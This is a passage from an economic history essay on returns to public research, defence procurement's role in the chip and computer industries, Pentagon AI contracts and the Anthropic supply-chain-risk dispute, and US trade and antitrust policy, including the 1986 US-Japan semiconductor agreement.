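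The OECD's *The Sources of Economic Growth in OECD Countries* (2003), which Kealey cites, is more negative about public research. Its regressions compare growth across rich countries in the late twentieth century. Countries where businesses did more research grew faster, but research by other institutions, mainly universities and public laboratories, showed no benefit and even appeared harmful. The OECD suggested that public research might be crowding out private research, but warned that such regressions could miss benefits that take a long time to appear.

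That warning matters because Fieldhouse and Mertens find little effect in the first several years and the largest effects near the end of their 15-year window. Countries also differ in many ways that affect both growth and research, and a sample of a few dozen is too small to separate them all. A slow-growing country might also spend more on public laboratories in the hope of catching up.

The regressions also classify research by who did it rather than who paid for it. When the Air Force paid a company to develop a radar, the OECD would have counted the work as business research. A large part of the American system therefore belongs to the category that did well in the regressions. This argument applies less to nondefence research today, since businesses receive only about 15% of the public money for it. The OECD result should slightly lower confidence in public laboratories, but it is much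 weaker evidence than studies that follow particular changes in funding.

### Defence and nondefence research

Defence research is harder to judge. Fieldhouse and Mertens find that productivity is higher about two to eight years after an increase in defence research appropriations, then declines, though the decline is generally not statistically significant. Their estimates of the elasticity range from −0.13 to 0.20, each with a wide margin of error. These estimates are too imprecise to distinguish a large benefit from none, so they don't show that defence research was useless.

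They offer two reasons why defence research might help the civilian economy less. Military secrecy keeps other firms from using the results, and the money pays for a different kind of work. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to development, often of particular weapons. More of each extra nondefence dollar went to basic research, up to 32 cents, and the increase in basic research funding lasted longer.

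Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen reach a more favourable conclusion in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2025), which compares industries across OECD countries, and firms within France, as defence research budgets rise and fall. When government research funding for an industry rose by 10%, private research there rose by about 5%, and productivity improved.

Both studies could be right, because an industry can grow by hiring engineers whom other industries then lack. Whether a study finds crowding in or crowding out may also depend on how long after the public spending it measures the effect. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, an extra dollar of defence research capital went with 85 cents more private research capital after five years, but up to 88 cents less in the longer run.

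Juan Antolin-Diaz and Paolo Surico also find benefits in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending* (2025). Using 125 years of American data, they find that increases in military spending raised output and productivity in the long run, which they attribute to the larger share of government spending that then went to research. Their data include the Second World War, when military research was most intense, while Fieldhouse and Mertens's data start after it. But military spending also includes many equipment orders, whose effects on the chip and computer industries are a separate matter.

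Antolin-Diaz and Surico also estimate the effect of public research directly, without separating defence from the rest, and find a larger gain in productivity than Fieldhouse and Mertens do. One possible reason is that they use changes in spending instead of appropriations. If contractors start hiring once Congress approves the money, some of the response comes before the spending, so dating the change by the spending can distort the estimate.

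The wartime office provides the strongest evidence that military research can have civilian benefits. The clusters it funded were still extending their lead 25 years later, well beyond Fieldhouse and Mertens's 15-year window. Gazzani and colleagues also find a positive effect from patents that the Defense Department funded, though a smaller one than from medical or basic science. Defence research has probably helped the civilian economy at times, especially when it involved a broad technology such as electronics, but nobody has a reliable figure for its average return.

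### The budget office's model

In July 2026 Campbell and colleagues estimated what would happen if Congress added $30 billion a year to nondefence research from 2027 to 2036, an increase of about a third. They gave equal weight to two models.

Campbell and colleagues model research as a stock of capital. They take its effect on productivity mainly from Fieldhouse and Mertens, but assume that research capital loses 7% of its value a year instead of the official 16%. The official rate describes how quickly an owner stops profiting from an idea, but other people can use the idea for much longer. Campbell and colleagues based their rate on how quickly later inventors stop citing old patents. In their model, the productivity gain peaks at 0.4% in 2047.

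The other model follows what the money buys, with about 54% going to pay people and the rest to things such as equipment and buildings. The extra funding draws some people into research for as long as it lasts and lets others earn doctorates, which make them more productive for the rest of their careers. Campbell and colleagues estimate each researcher's contribution largely from a study of inventors who moved between countries. They also make several guesses, such as that researchers who don't patent contribute half as much as those who do. In this model, the extra funding raises GDP by only about 0.1% in 2056, compared with 0.3% in the capital model.

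The table compares their results with the other estimates of GDP gained per public dollar. All the figures discount later gains, but they cover different periods and use different discount rates.

| Estimate | What it covers | GDP gained per public dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Nondefence research capital, maintained for ever | $7.43 |
| Gazzani and colleagues | All publicly funded research, about eight years after a patent | $8.86 |
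| Budget office, capital model | Nondefence research, 30 years | $5.41 |
| Budget office, model of people and equipment | Nondefence research, 30 years | $2.24 |
| Budget office, average of both | Nondefence research, 30 years | $3.82 |

The budget office's figures assume that Congress cuts other spending to pay for the research. If it borrows the money, the average falls to $3.57, because higher interest rates discourage some private investment. Only 48 cents of that arrives in the first ten years, so the research would look like a poor investment to a Congress that considers only that decade.

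Cuts have roughly the opposite effect. Each dollar that Congress cut from nondefence research to reduce borrowing would cost about $3.64 in GDP over 30 years. If this estimate is right, the science cuts that the Trump administration proposed would have cost the country several times what they saved, though most of the losses would have come after the administration left office.

Research can be a good investment for the country without paying for itself in the federal budget. Fieldhouse and Mertens think it is a good investment and also pays for itself. They estimate that a dollar of research capital adds $1.71 to yearly GDP and takes 16 cents of new spending a year to maintain. A tax of just over 9 cents on each dollar of that added GDP would cover the maintenance, and federal taxes take more than this. Campbell and colleagues agree that extra tax revenue recovers part of the cost, but they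 expect faster growth to raise the interest rate on the government's whole debt. They estimate that each dollar of research adds $2.32 to deficits over 30 years if the government borrows the money, or 11 cents if Congress cuts other spending instead.

The model is careful, but it shouldn't count as separate confirmation of Fieldhouse and Mertens because both halves depend heavily on Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimates, as Campbell and colleagues acknowledge. They know of no other study that measures how federal funding changes the national number of researchers and new doctorates. The lower figure leaves out some benefits, such as the training of postdoctoral researchers, so it may be too low. A return of two to five dollars per dollar is a reasonable working estimate for nondefence research, but much of it depends on a single set of data.

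### Evidence that could settle it

More studies of the same budget history would help only a little, because they would all draw their evidence from the space race. Agencies could produce more useful evidence by choosing by lottery among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. Researchers could then follow the winners and losers for twenty years and count their patents, companies and students. They would also need to record what the losers did, since the dispute over crowding out depends on whether those scientists found private money, moved to industry or left research.

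Even a perfect lottery for research funding would not capture benefits that reach everyone, including the losers. To measure those benefits, economists need large changes in funding for whole fields or countries. For defence research, they also need to follow the effects for longer than 15 years and separate work that stayed secret from work that the government released.

The Trump administration's grant terminations may provide some of this evidence. If Kealey is right, private research should grow in the fields that lost the most public money. If Nelson and Arrow are right, those fields should shrink, and nearby industries should suffer later. The administration didn't choose the grants at random, so economists will have to compare fields that were on similar paths before the terminations. Any effect on private research could show within a few years, but the effect on productivity probably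 won't be clear until the late 2030s.

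## Did defence buying create the chip and computer industries?

Nobody has a reliable figure for what military research did for the civilian economy. In electronics, the armed forces may have done more by buying products than by funding research. Langlois (2019), in *Computers and Semiconductors*, describes scholars as "essentially unanimous" that government research support mattered far less to the chip industry than government orders did. This compares only two kinds of public spending. It is harder to say whether the industry would have developed without either, and whether it would still have been American.

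### What an order adds to a grant

A research grant pays for effort, so the recipient keeps the money even if the idea fails, whereas an order pays only for products that work. A firm that wants the order has to solve manufacturing problems as well as scientific ones, often at its own expense until it can deliver. With a large order, the firm also knows how much it is likely to sell, which makes it easier to justify a new factory.

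In the 1950s the armed forces had good reason to pay for better electronics, because their equipment ran on bulky, fragile vacuum tubes. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND Corporation paper, cites a 1952 study in which tube problems kept 60% of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. Transistors, small solid devices that switch or amplify a current, replaced the tubes. In the later 1950s military buyers paid about twice as much as private ones for such devices. In return they demanded parts that rarely failed and could survive heat and radiation. They also told the makers in detail what went wrong, and paid in instalments as work progressed, which gave young firms cash before delivery.

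Military buyers usually insisted on a *second source*, meaning another American firm that could make an identical part. Without one, a missile built around a circuit would be delayed if the circuit's only maker ran into trouble. Mowery (2011) explains in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* that the original supplier had to share its designs and enough of its manufacturing methods for the second firm's part to match. This sharing spread knowledge through the industry. Second sourcing also helped small firms, because customers were more willing to rely on a start-up's new product if a larger company made it too.

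The military bought semiconductors mostly from new firms, while federal research money went mostly to established makers of vacuum tubes. In 1959 new firms such as Texas Instruments received only 22% of federal research contracts for semiconductors, although they made 63% of the industry's sales. Their share of sales to the military was slightly higher, at 69%, according to figures that Ran (2007) quotes in *Defense Procurement Funding to Business Enterprises*, a student thesis.

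Some defence spending went towards improving manufacturing rather than buying research or finished parts. By 1953 the Defense Department was paying for trial production lines at five large companies, and in 1956 the Army committed $14 million to help twelve firms manufacture transistors better. The firms paid for the buildings and machines. The spending may have mattered a good deal, because early transistors were very hard to make reliably.

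### Apollo, Minuteman II and the price of a chip

An *integrated circuit*, or chip, puts many transistors and their connections on one piece of material. Engineers wanted it because a machine with thousands of separate parts can fail at any of the joints between them. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working circuit in 1958. The next year, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor saw how to make such circuits in quantity using his company's new *planar process*, which builds up a device in layers on a flat surface.

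Private customers were doubtful about integrated circuits at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. Two government decisions in 1962 moved the circuits into large-scale production. NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force chose them for the guidance system of Minuteman II, a nuclear missile.

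According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 integrated circuits at $20 to $30 each and was the largest user until Minuteman overtook it in 1965. The circuits cost $4 million to $6 million in total, a small part of government spending on integrated circuits in those years. An order of this size mattered most in 1962 and 1963, when the whole industry shipped only $20 million worth. Texas Instruments won a contract to design 22 special circuits for Minuteman, and two other companies also developed circuits for it.

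The Apollo computer used Fairchild's planar circuits, although Texas Instruments had made the first integrated circuit. The Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* describes how Eldon Hall, who led the computer's design at MIT, was disappointed by Texas Instruments' slow progress and kept watching other makers. A customer who can switch suppliers puts more pressure on them than a research sponsor usually does.

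The economist John Tilton published the standard yearly figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), and Slomovic reproduces his figures for shipments and the government's share. The last column of the table is shipments divided by the average price.

| Year | Shipments ($ million) | Government share | Average price | Implied output (million circuits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 100% | $50.00 | 0.08 |
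| 1963 | 16 | 94% | $31.60 | 0.5 |
| 1964 | 41 | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2 |
| 1965 | 79 | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5 |
| 1966 | 148 | 53% | $5.05 | 29 |
| 1967 | 228 | 43% | $3.32 | 69 |
| 1968 | 312 | 37% | $2.33 | 134 |

The government bought about $111 million of the first $140 million worth of integrated circuits, and the price fell by 95% in six years. The government's share is not known exactly, and Mowery gives another series in which it had already fallen to 55% in 1965, when computer makers bought 35%. In both series the government was almost the only customer at the start and a minority customer by the end of the decade.

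### The learning curve

Manufacturers often find that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time their total output to date doubles. Workers make fewer mistakes, engineers adjust the machines, and a smaller share of the product goes in the bin. The formula for this *learning curve* is

C(Q) = C(1) × (1 − r)^(log₂ Q),

where C(Q) is the cost of a unit after Q units, C(1) is the cost of the first, and r is the fall with each doubling. If r is 25% and a circuit costs $10 when a firm has made a million of them, it will cost $7.50 at two million and about $5.60 at four million.

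Tilton put r at 20 to 30% for early semiconductor devices, and the figures in the table fit this. Total output to date grew from 0.08 million circuits in 1962 to about 244 million in 1968, which is between eleven and twelve doublings. The price fell to 4.7% of its 1962 level, which is a fall of 23% per doubling.

The good fit doesn't prove that volume made the circuits cheap. Output grew over time, so some of the fall in price may have come from better equipment and ideas that would have arrived anyway, and lower prices led people to buy more. Prices are also an imperfect guide to costs. A firm that expects higher volume to lower its costs may sell below cost to win that volume. By May 1964 Fairchild had cut some of its prices from $25 to $5, and the trade magazine Electronics (1964) asked whether a price war had begun.

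The curve allows a rough estimate of the effect of government orders, assuming that private customers would have bought the same number of circuits without the government in the market and that all buyers paid the same price. Without government orders, makers would have produced about 3 million circuits by the end of 1965 instead of 12 million, or two doublings fewer, and a circuit would have cost about $14 instead of $8.33. Private orders alone would have brought the total past 12 million during 1966, so on these assumptions government buying brought the lower price forward by less than a year.

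This estimate overstates the role of private customers, however. They bought almost nothing when a circuit cost $50 or $32, and many of those who bought at $8 did so because government orders had brought the price down. The case for procurement therefore depends on how long the makers would have waited for private buyers willing to pay the early prices. IBM's decision on the 360 suggests that the wait could have been several years. But Texas Instruments had the commercial market in mind from the beginning, and built a small computer to show what its circuits could do. A firm that expected a large private market might have cut its prices early to reach it, as Fairchild did in 1964.

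Once private demand had started, it grew without much help. Langlois argues that cheaper chips made computers cheaper, so people bought more computers, and the extra demand lowered the cost of chips again. By 1978 the government bought only 10% of American integrated circuits. So government orders probably brought the chip industry forward by some years, which is a large achievement, but the industry would probably have emerged without them.

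### Who paid for the inventions

It is harder to credit the state with the inventions behind the chip industry than with the industry itself. Three scientists at Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. AT&T wanted a better way to switch telephone calls. The Defense Department had not directly funded the work, and the laboratory's managers told the military about the transistor only a week before the public announcement because they feared the military would classify it.

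*The indispensable and effective role of public policy*, from American Compass, a conservative group that favours industrial policy, says public money paid for roughly 25% of Bell Labs' transistor research. Bell Labs could still have invented the transistor with private money if most of the public money came afterwards, as Mowery's account suggests. The government began offering Bell contracts soon after seeing the device in 1948.

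The better argument for a public role concerns Purdue University, where physicists were working on semiconducting amplifiers with Army money. An Army official thought they were about six months away from discovering the transistor themselves. The Purdue group and the Bell scientists had both built on wartime radar research. So even if the transistor didn't need public money, it may not have needed AT&T's either.

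The military's own attempts to shrink electronic equipment mostly failed. Between 1950 and 1953 the Navy spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy, which automated the assembly of small circuits. The system worked, but new ways of making transistors had made it obsolete by the time the project finished. From 1957 to 1963 the Army spent $26 million, mainly at the electronics company RCA, on the Micromodule, a scheme for building equipment from tiny standard parts. The Air Force preferred "molecular electronics", which aimed to make a block of material work as a circuit without separate parts inside it. None of these programmes had a place for the integrated circuit.

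Kilby did his early work without government funding, though his employer knew what the military wanted. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract after he had shown that the idea worked. A 1977 MIT study for the government concluded that hardly any major semiconductor innovation had come directly from a defence project. Historians whom Ran cites suggest that military programmes at RCA and Westinghouse were part of the reason those companies fell behind, because their engineers spent years on the wrong approach.

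Officials therefore chose the wrong designs but correctly identified the need for small, light and reliable equipment. As a buyer, the military could switch when someone else produced a better design. Mowery compares the prospect of a large order to a prize, since it led Texas Instruments to invest its own money in a product that met military requirements. This history supports both Hayek's doubts about officials who pick a technical approach and Mazzucato's view that a government can give firms a direction without choosing the winner. In Apollo and Minuteman, however, the government gave that direction by offering to buy products.

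### SAGE and IBM

The government played a larger part in developing the computer. The Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, the first fully electronic American computer, to calculate the paths of shells. At least nineteen government-funded projects produced computers between 1945 and 1955. The federal government paid for 59% of the computer research at seven leading companies, including IBM, from 1949 to 1959.

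The largest military order was for SAGE, a network of computers that combined radar signals to detect Soviet bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supervised the project in the 1950s, and IBM supplied more than fifty large machines. A division of the RAND Corporation, which soon became a separate company, wrote most of the programs. Few people knew how to write software on that scale, so the company trained hundreds of programmers and encouraged them to move on to other employers. IBM later drew on its experience with SAGE to build a reservation system with American Airlines.

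IBM's most successful computer of the decade was a smaller machine, the 650. Before deciding to build it, IBM forecast sales of 250, including 50 to the federal government. The government orders helped persuade IBM to go ahead, and it sold 1,800 because far more businesses wanted a computer than it had expected. In a case like this, a modest government order can have a large effect by helping to persuade a firm to build a product whose market it has underestimated.

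But the armed forces bought from IBM largely because it could deliver. It already had factories that made precise office machines and salesmen who knew the businesses that used them. Langlois notes that much government policy on research funding and competition was meant to stop IBM from dominating the industry. Military orders nonetheless helped make IBM a national champion. By 1966 federal agencies had no more than 10% of the computers in use in America.

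### Britain, Japan and West Germany

Britain's weak record suggests that military research alone was not enough to create these industries. Geoffrey Dummer, who worked at a British military radar laboratory, published the idea of the integrated circuit in 1952, six years before Kilby built one. The University of Manchester ran the first working computer with a stored program in June 1948. Yet by the late 1970s all of Western Europe made less than 7% of the world's integrated circuits.

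Mowery quotes the economist Franco Malerba on why Europe's support achieved less. American spending was much larger, and the missile and space programmes expanded in the late 1950s and early 1960s as Britain was scaling back its own. American contracts paid more for development and went mostly to firms, whereas European ones favoured research and gave more of the money to government and university laboratories. European defence ministries also preferred established suppliers. The comparison fits the view that purchases had more effect than research funding. It can't isolate the effect of purchases, because the United States also had a much larger commercial market and many more new firms.

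Japan built a strong chip industry without a large military customer. Its share of world production rose from 18% in 1978 to 30% in 1985, by which time five of the ten largest companies that sold semiconductors on the open market were Japanese. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, strongly emphasise who buys an industry's chips, and Japanese chipmakers had large customers at home in consumer electronics. But Japanese firms expanded after somebody else had paid for the most expensive early circuits, and an industry can rely on private demand more easily when it follows than when it goes first.

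West Germany also prospered with little defence research, mostly through cars, chemicals and machinery, but it never led in chips. Its success is good evidence that a rich industrial country doesn't need a large defence budget, but little evidence on whether such a budget helps a country to be first in a new and costly technology.

### Guaranteed orders and open competitions

The history of chips is a single case, so economists have looked for more general evidence. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to publicly traded American companies and found that research contracts led firms to put more of their own money into science. The firms apparently did this to improve their chances of winning later production contracts, which a firm that does well on the research can often expect to receive without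 competing.

The effect has weakened as the government has increasingly awarded research and production contracts separately. Belenzon and Cioaca also use a model to show that promising production to the firm that does the research can produce better quality at a lower total cost, if that firm can also manufacture the product. Texas Instruments could do this, but a university cannot.

A guarantee also has a drawback, because it protects the supplier from competitors. In the 1960s the military partly solved this by offering large orders but requiring second sources. That requirement weakens the incentive the orders create, since a firm has less reason to invest in a product that it must teach a rival to make. Chip firms accepted these terms, partly because a new firm could also earn money as the second source for another firm's product while it built a market for its own.

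In *Opening Up Military Innovation* (2021), Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje and colleagues used Air Force research awards to small firms to test how closely the military should specify what it wants. Conventional competitions asked for a particular technology, while open ones let firms propose anything the Air Force might find useful. The researchers compared firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. Winning an open competition made a firm more likely to attract venture capital, obtain patents and sell its technology to the military. Winning a conventional one had no such benefit, but it did make a firm more likely to win further awards of the same kind.

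These were small research awards, so they are only indirect evidence about large orders, but the result matches the history. The Micromodule programme specified how to build small equipment and failed. Apollo and Minuteman specified what the equipment had to do, and could use the integrated circuit, which no military programme had planned.

### The military as a small customer

The Pentagon lost most of its influence over chips as its share of the market fell. By the late 1970s, commercial chips were often more advanced than those in weapons. In 1980 the Pentagon started a programme for very high speed integrated circuits. It was planned to last six years and cost about $200 million, but it lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and, in Mowery's judgement, failed to meet its objectives.

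Military customers then accounted for about 7% of American semiconductor sales. From the beginning, Intel refused to take part and developed its own advanced chips for commercial buyers. Participating companies complained that security rules kept them from using the results in the much larger civilian market. Slomovic reports that by 1988 only one weapon system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving the new chips. By the 1980s a leading company could turn down the kind of military order that in 1962 could determine what the industry made next.

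The Pentagon's position in frontier AI is closer to its position in the 1980s. In 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million was about 0.2% of what American companies committed to AI infrastructure that year, by Kratsios's count. The labs also sell to the military through cloud companies and defence contractors, so total military sales are hard to establish, but private customers clearly provide most of the labs' income.

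The agreements also guarantee much less than the chip orders did. OpenAI's was for prototypes, under a type of contract that avoids many of the ordinary purchasing rules. The Defense Department announced it in June 2025 with a value of $200 million but committed only about $2 million at the start, from the research budget. In the 1950s military buyers paid twice the commercial price for new devices, whereas in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Sales at that price do little to cover a young industry's high early costs.

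The Pentagon can still use AI contracts to ask for things that private customers don't need, such as models that run on classified networks. A guaranteed order might do here what Minuteman did, because no commercial market will pay for the work. But a lab with a large private business can refuse terms it dislikes, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label that can shut a supplier out of military systems even when it sells through another contractor. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer,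 the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The Pentagon's purchases were evidently not valuable enough to make Anthropic give up its conditions. The government then turned to a legal power that affects more of the market than its own purchases do, because many private customers also work for the military. This power can keep a model out of defence work and make other labs more cautious about setting conditions, but unlike a large order, it gives nobody a reason to build a better model.

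The court's reasoning also points to a difference between chips and models. Texas Instruments had no control over a circuit once it was inside a missile. An AI company may keep updating its model after the sale and can train it to refuse some requests, so a military buyer has reason to worry about depending on one supplier. The old remedy was a second source. Agreements with four labs partly serve that purpose, but the labs' models are not identical, so the military would have to retest its systems after switching. An exact second source would require a lab to give its trained model to a competitor, which would be far harder to accept than sharing the design of a $20 circuit.

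## Were American technology markets protected or open?

The companies that made circuits for Apollo and Minuteman were all American, and a foreign firm would have had little chance of winning those orders. But it could sell radios to American shoppers if it paid a modest tariff. Tariffs and government buying rules determine whether foreign goods can compete. Competition law affects whether new domestic firms can compete, and immigration and patent rules affect how easily people and ideas move. The United States was often open in one of these respects and closed in another.

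### Tariffs before 1945

The economist Ha-Joon Chang argues in Foreign Policy In Focus' *Kicking Away the Ladder* that almost every rich country protected its industries while catching up, then recommended free trade to others once ahead. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, argued in 1791 that new American industries could not get started against established foreign ones unless the government helped them through their early losses. Economists call this the *infant industry* argument for protection. Chang says American industries were "literally the most protected in the world until 1945". The table gives some of his figures for average tariffs on manufactured goods.

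| Country | 1820 | 1875 | 1913 | 1925 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35–45% | 40–50% | 44% | 37% | 14% |
| Britain | 45–55% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Germany (Prussia in 1820) | 8–12% | 4–6% | 13% | 20% | 26% |

The figures support Chang's description of the United States, but Germany became a great industrial power with much lower tariffs. Chang accepts this and credits the German state with other kinds of help, such as technical education. High tariffs were therefore not necessary for catching up, although they might still have helped.

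The economic historian Douglas Irwin doubts that high tariffs made countries rich. In a review of Chang's *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Irwin (2004) objects that Chang studied only countries that succeeded. If many other countries also had high tariffs but stayed poor, the success of Chang's countries is weak evidence that tariffs helped.

Irwin had already examined the American case in *Tariffs and Growth in Late Nineteenth Century America* (2001). Between 1870 and 1913, output per person grew by 1.8% a year in the United States and by 1.0% in Britain, which had free trade. But total factor productivity grew by about 0.3% a year in both countries. Americans pulled ahead mainly by saving and investing more, and much of the new capital went into railways and housing, which don't compete with imports. The tariff may even have slowed investment by raising the price of foreign machinery.

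Irwin also estimates what would have happened if Congress had abolished a 40% tariff on manufactured goods in 1869. Imports of these goods would have roughly doubled, and about 480,000 factory workers, or 4% of the labour force, would have needed other jobs. If they had all become farmers, growth in the whole economy would have fallen only from 1.50% to 1.48% a year, even though productivity grew more slowly in farming. (These rates come from a different series.) Farmers also produced less to begin with, so American output per worker would have fallen from 92% to 88% of the British level. This loss would have been real but small compared with the later American gains. Many of the largest gains came in transport, utilities and distribution, which no tariff protected.

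The calculation assumes that American factories would have improved just as fast without the tariff, which proponents of the infant industry argument dispute. Klein and Meissner (2024) test this assumption in *Did Tariffs Make American Manufacturing Great?*, using data on more than 80 industries from 1870 to 1909. Simply comparing industries with high and low tariffs could mislead, because successful industries may have been better at lobbying for protection. They therefore use changes in tariff rates that Congress didn't vote on. Many tariffs were a fixed sum per unit, so the percentage rate rose when foreign prices fell. For example, a tariff of 10 cents a pound is 20% of a foreign price of 50 cents, and it becomes 40% if that price falls to 25 cents.

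Klein and Meissner find that higher tariffs increased an industry's output and employment but lowered its output per worker, apparently because they allowed small, inefficient firms to enter. Their method is imperfect because a change in foreign prices can affect American factories in ways other than through tariffs. NBER's summary of the study, *Tariffs and US Labor Productivity* (2025), adds that tariffs may have raised productivity in about two dozen of the most advanced industries of the time, though the estimates are very uncertain. The evidence against tariffs is therefore fairly strong in general but weaker for new technologies, which matter most to the argument about AI.

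### Low tariffs and domestic defence orders

Whatever tariffs did before 1945, they can't explain much of the postwar lead, because the United States was cutting them as the lead grew. By Irwin's figures, the average American tariff fell from over 50% in the early 1930s to just above 10% in the early 1950s. By 1950, American tariffs on manufactured goods were lower than Britain's or Germany's. Productivity also grew faster after 1950 than before 1913, but Irwin warns that this timing alone doesn't show that free trade was the cause.

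Chips followed the same pattern. Irwin reports in a longer study of the industry that the United States had a 6% tariff on imported chips in 1978, half of Japan's. The two governments abolished most of these tariffs in 1985, when Europe still charged 17% and South Korea 30%. American chipmakers had lobbied for abolition. By their own estimate, American firms shipped three quarters of the country's imported chips, so they were paying much of the tariff themselves.

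Defence buying was much less open. The Buy American Act of 1933 required federal agencies to prefer American goods, and in 1962 the Defense Department began adding 50% to many foreign bids before comparing them with American ones. A foreign part priced at $20 counted as $30, so an American supplier could win the order at $29. Secret work also required security clearances, which were hard for foreign companies to get.

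Chang argues that the government kept helping industry through defence orders and research after tariffs fell. His argument is strong for the early years of the chip industry. But hardly any foreign firm could have supplied integrated circuits in quantity in 1962, so the buying rules probably kept out few serious rivals. The Pentagon's high prices and large orders mattered more, and second sourcing kept some competition among its suppliers at home.

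### The AT&T decree

The telephone industry had much less competition. In the 1950s AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, owned 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities. They bought their equipment from AT&T's manufacturer, Western Electric, which made over 90% of all American telecommunications equipment. In 1949 the government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and divide it into three competing companies.

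The Defense Department lobbied against the break-up because it considered Bell vital to national defence. In 1956 AT&T and the government settled the case with a *consent decree*, a court order that both sides accept. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents without charge and stay out of industries other than telecommunications. The decree covered 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all American patents then in force. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

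*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measures how much other companies built on these patents by counting how often their patents cited Bell's. It compares these citations with citations of similar patents that Bell didn't own. Over the first five years, the decree increased citations of Bell's patents by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors, but only about 6% among large, old companies. Total patenting also grew 25% more in fields with the newly free patents than in similar fields without them.

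The decree did not increase innovation in telecommunications equipment, its main target. Bell's telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Rivals could now use Bell's inventions for free but had almost no one to sell their products to. The later journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

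The results don't show that governments should routinely make companies give away their patents. An ordinary firm might do less research if it expected to lose its patent rights. Bell had less reason to cut back, because it was a regulated monopoly that could earn a set return on its investment. Bell also didn't compete in most of the industries that benefited. Bell's own work building on these patents fell, but by less than other companies' work increased.

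Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the antitrust case had allowed the independent chip industry "to really get started". In their summary for VoxEU, Watzinger and colleagues agree that the case spread transistor technology faster, but say their main result doesn't depend on transistor patents. Newcomers did make use of the patents, and people who favour light regulation can cite them as evidence. But it took a seven-year government lawsuit to open the market to those newcomers, while the Defense Department was protecting the monopoly.

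### Refugee scientists

The United States also gained from scientists who had trained elsewhere. After the Nazis took power in 1933, they dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and many moved to America. *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), by the economists Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger, compared patenting by American inventors in the refugee chemists' research fields with patenting in the fields of other German chemists. American patenting rose by 31% in the refugees' fields, mostly because the refugees drew new people into those fields.

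This is good evidence that a few excellent scientists can change what a country invents, but these refugees were unusually accomplished, so a general increase in immigration might do less. American immigration law wasn't very open at the time. National quotas from the 1920s kept out many others trying to escape.

### The 1986 agreement with Japan

The best postwar test of protection in a leading technology is the 1986 semiconductor agreement with Japan. The dispute was mainly about memory chips, which store data in computers. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996) reports that the American share of the market for DRAM, the most important type, fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while Japan's share rose from under 30% to about 75%. In 1985 computer sales fell and chip prices collapsed. The price of one kind of DRAM chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985.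 Of the American companies that sold DRAM to others, only Texas Instruments and Micron stayed in the business.

American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of *dumping*, which means selling abroad below cost or below the price at home. They also complained that they had 55% of the European chip market but only 11% of Japan's. Irwin doubts both complaints. Weak demand accounted for three quarters of the fall in American firms' revenue in 1985, and Japanese firms were losing money too. American chipmakers also made it hard for Japanese firms to sell in the United States by dropping distributors that carried Japanese chips.

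Japan agreed to stop the dumping, and the Commerce Department set minimum prices for each Japanese company every quarter. In a secret letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. But Japan's trade ministry had no legal power to make companies raise prices or buy foreign chips. It pressed them to produce less, and many resisted at first. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping the agreement and put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

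The minimum prices mostly helped the companies they were meant to restrain. Japanese firms reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 from one generation of DRAM alone, which they could spend on developing the next. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, blames this partly on officials who ignored the learning curve. Suppose a chip costs $10 to make now but will cost $6 once the factory has more experience. The maker may sensibly charge $8 today to win the orders it needs to gain that experience. A minimum price based on today's cost prevents this and guarantees unusually high profits to firms already in the market. Those firms were mainly Japanese, since about 90% of memory production was Japanese.

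American computer makers and their customers paid for much of this. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* says chip prices more than doubled in little over a year, and cites an estimate by the economist Kenneth Flamm that this added over $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. Some of the increase would have happened anyway, because demand was recovering. But the minimum prices didn't apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy chips more cheaply than their American rivals. Irwin roughly estimates that the agreement created 2,300 jobs in American chipmaking and destroyed about as many in computer manufacturing.

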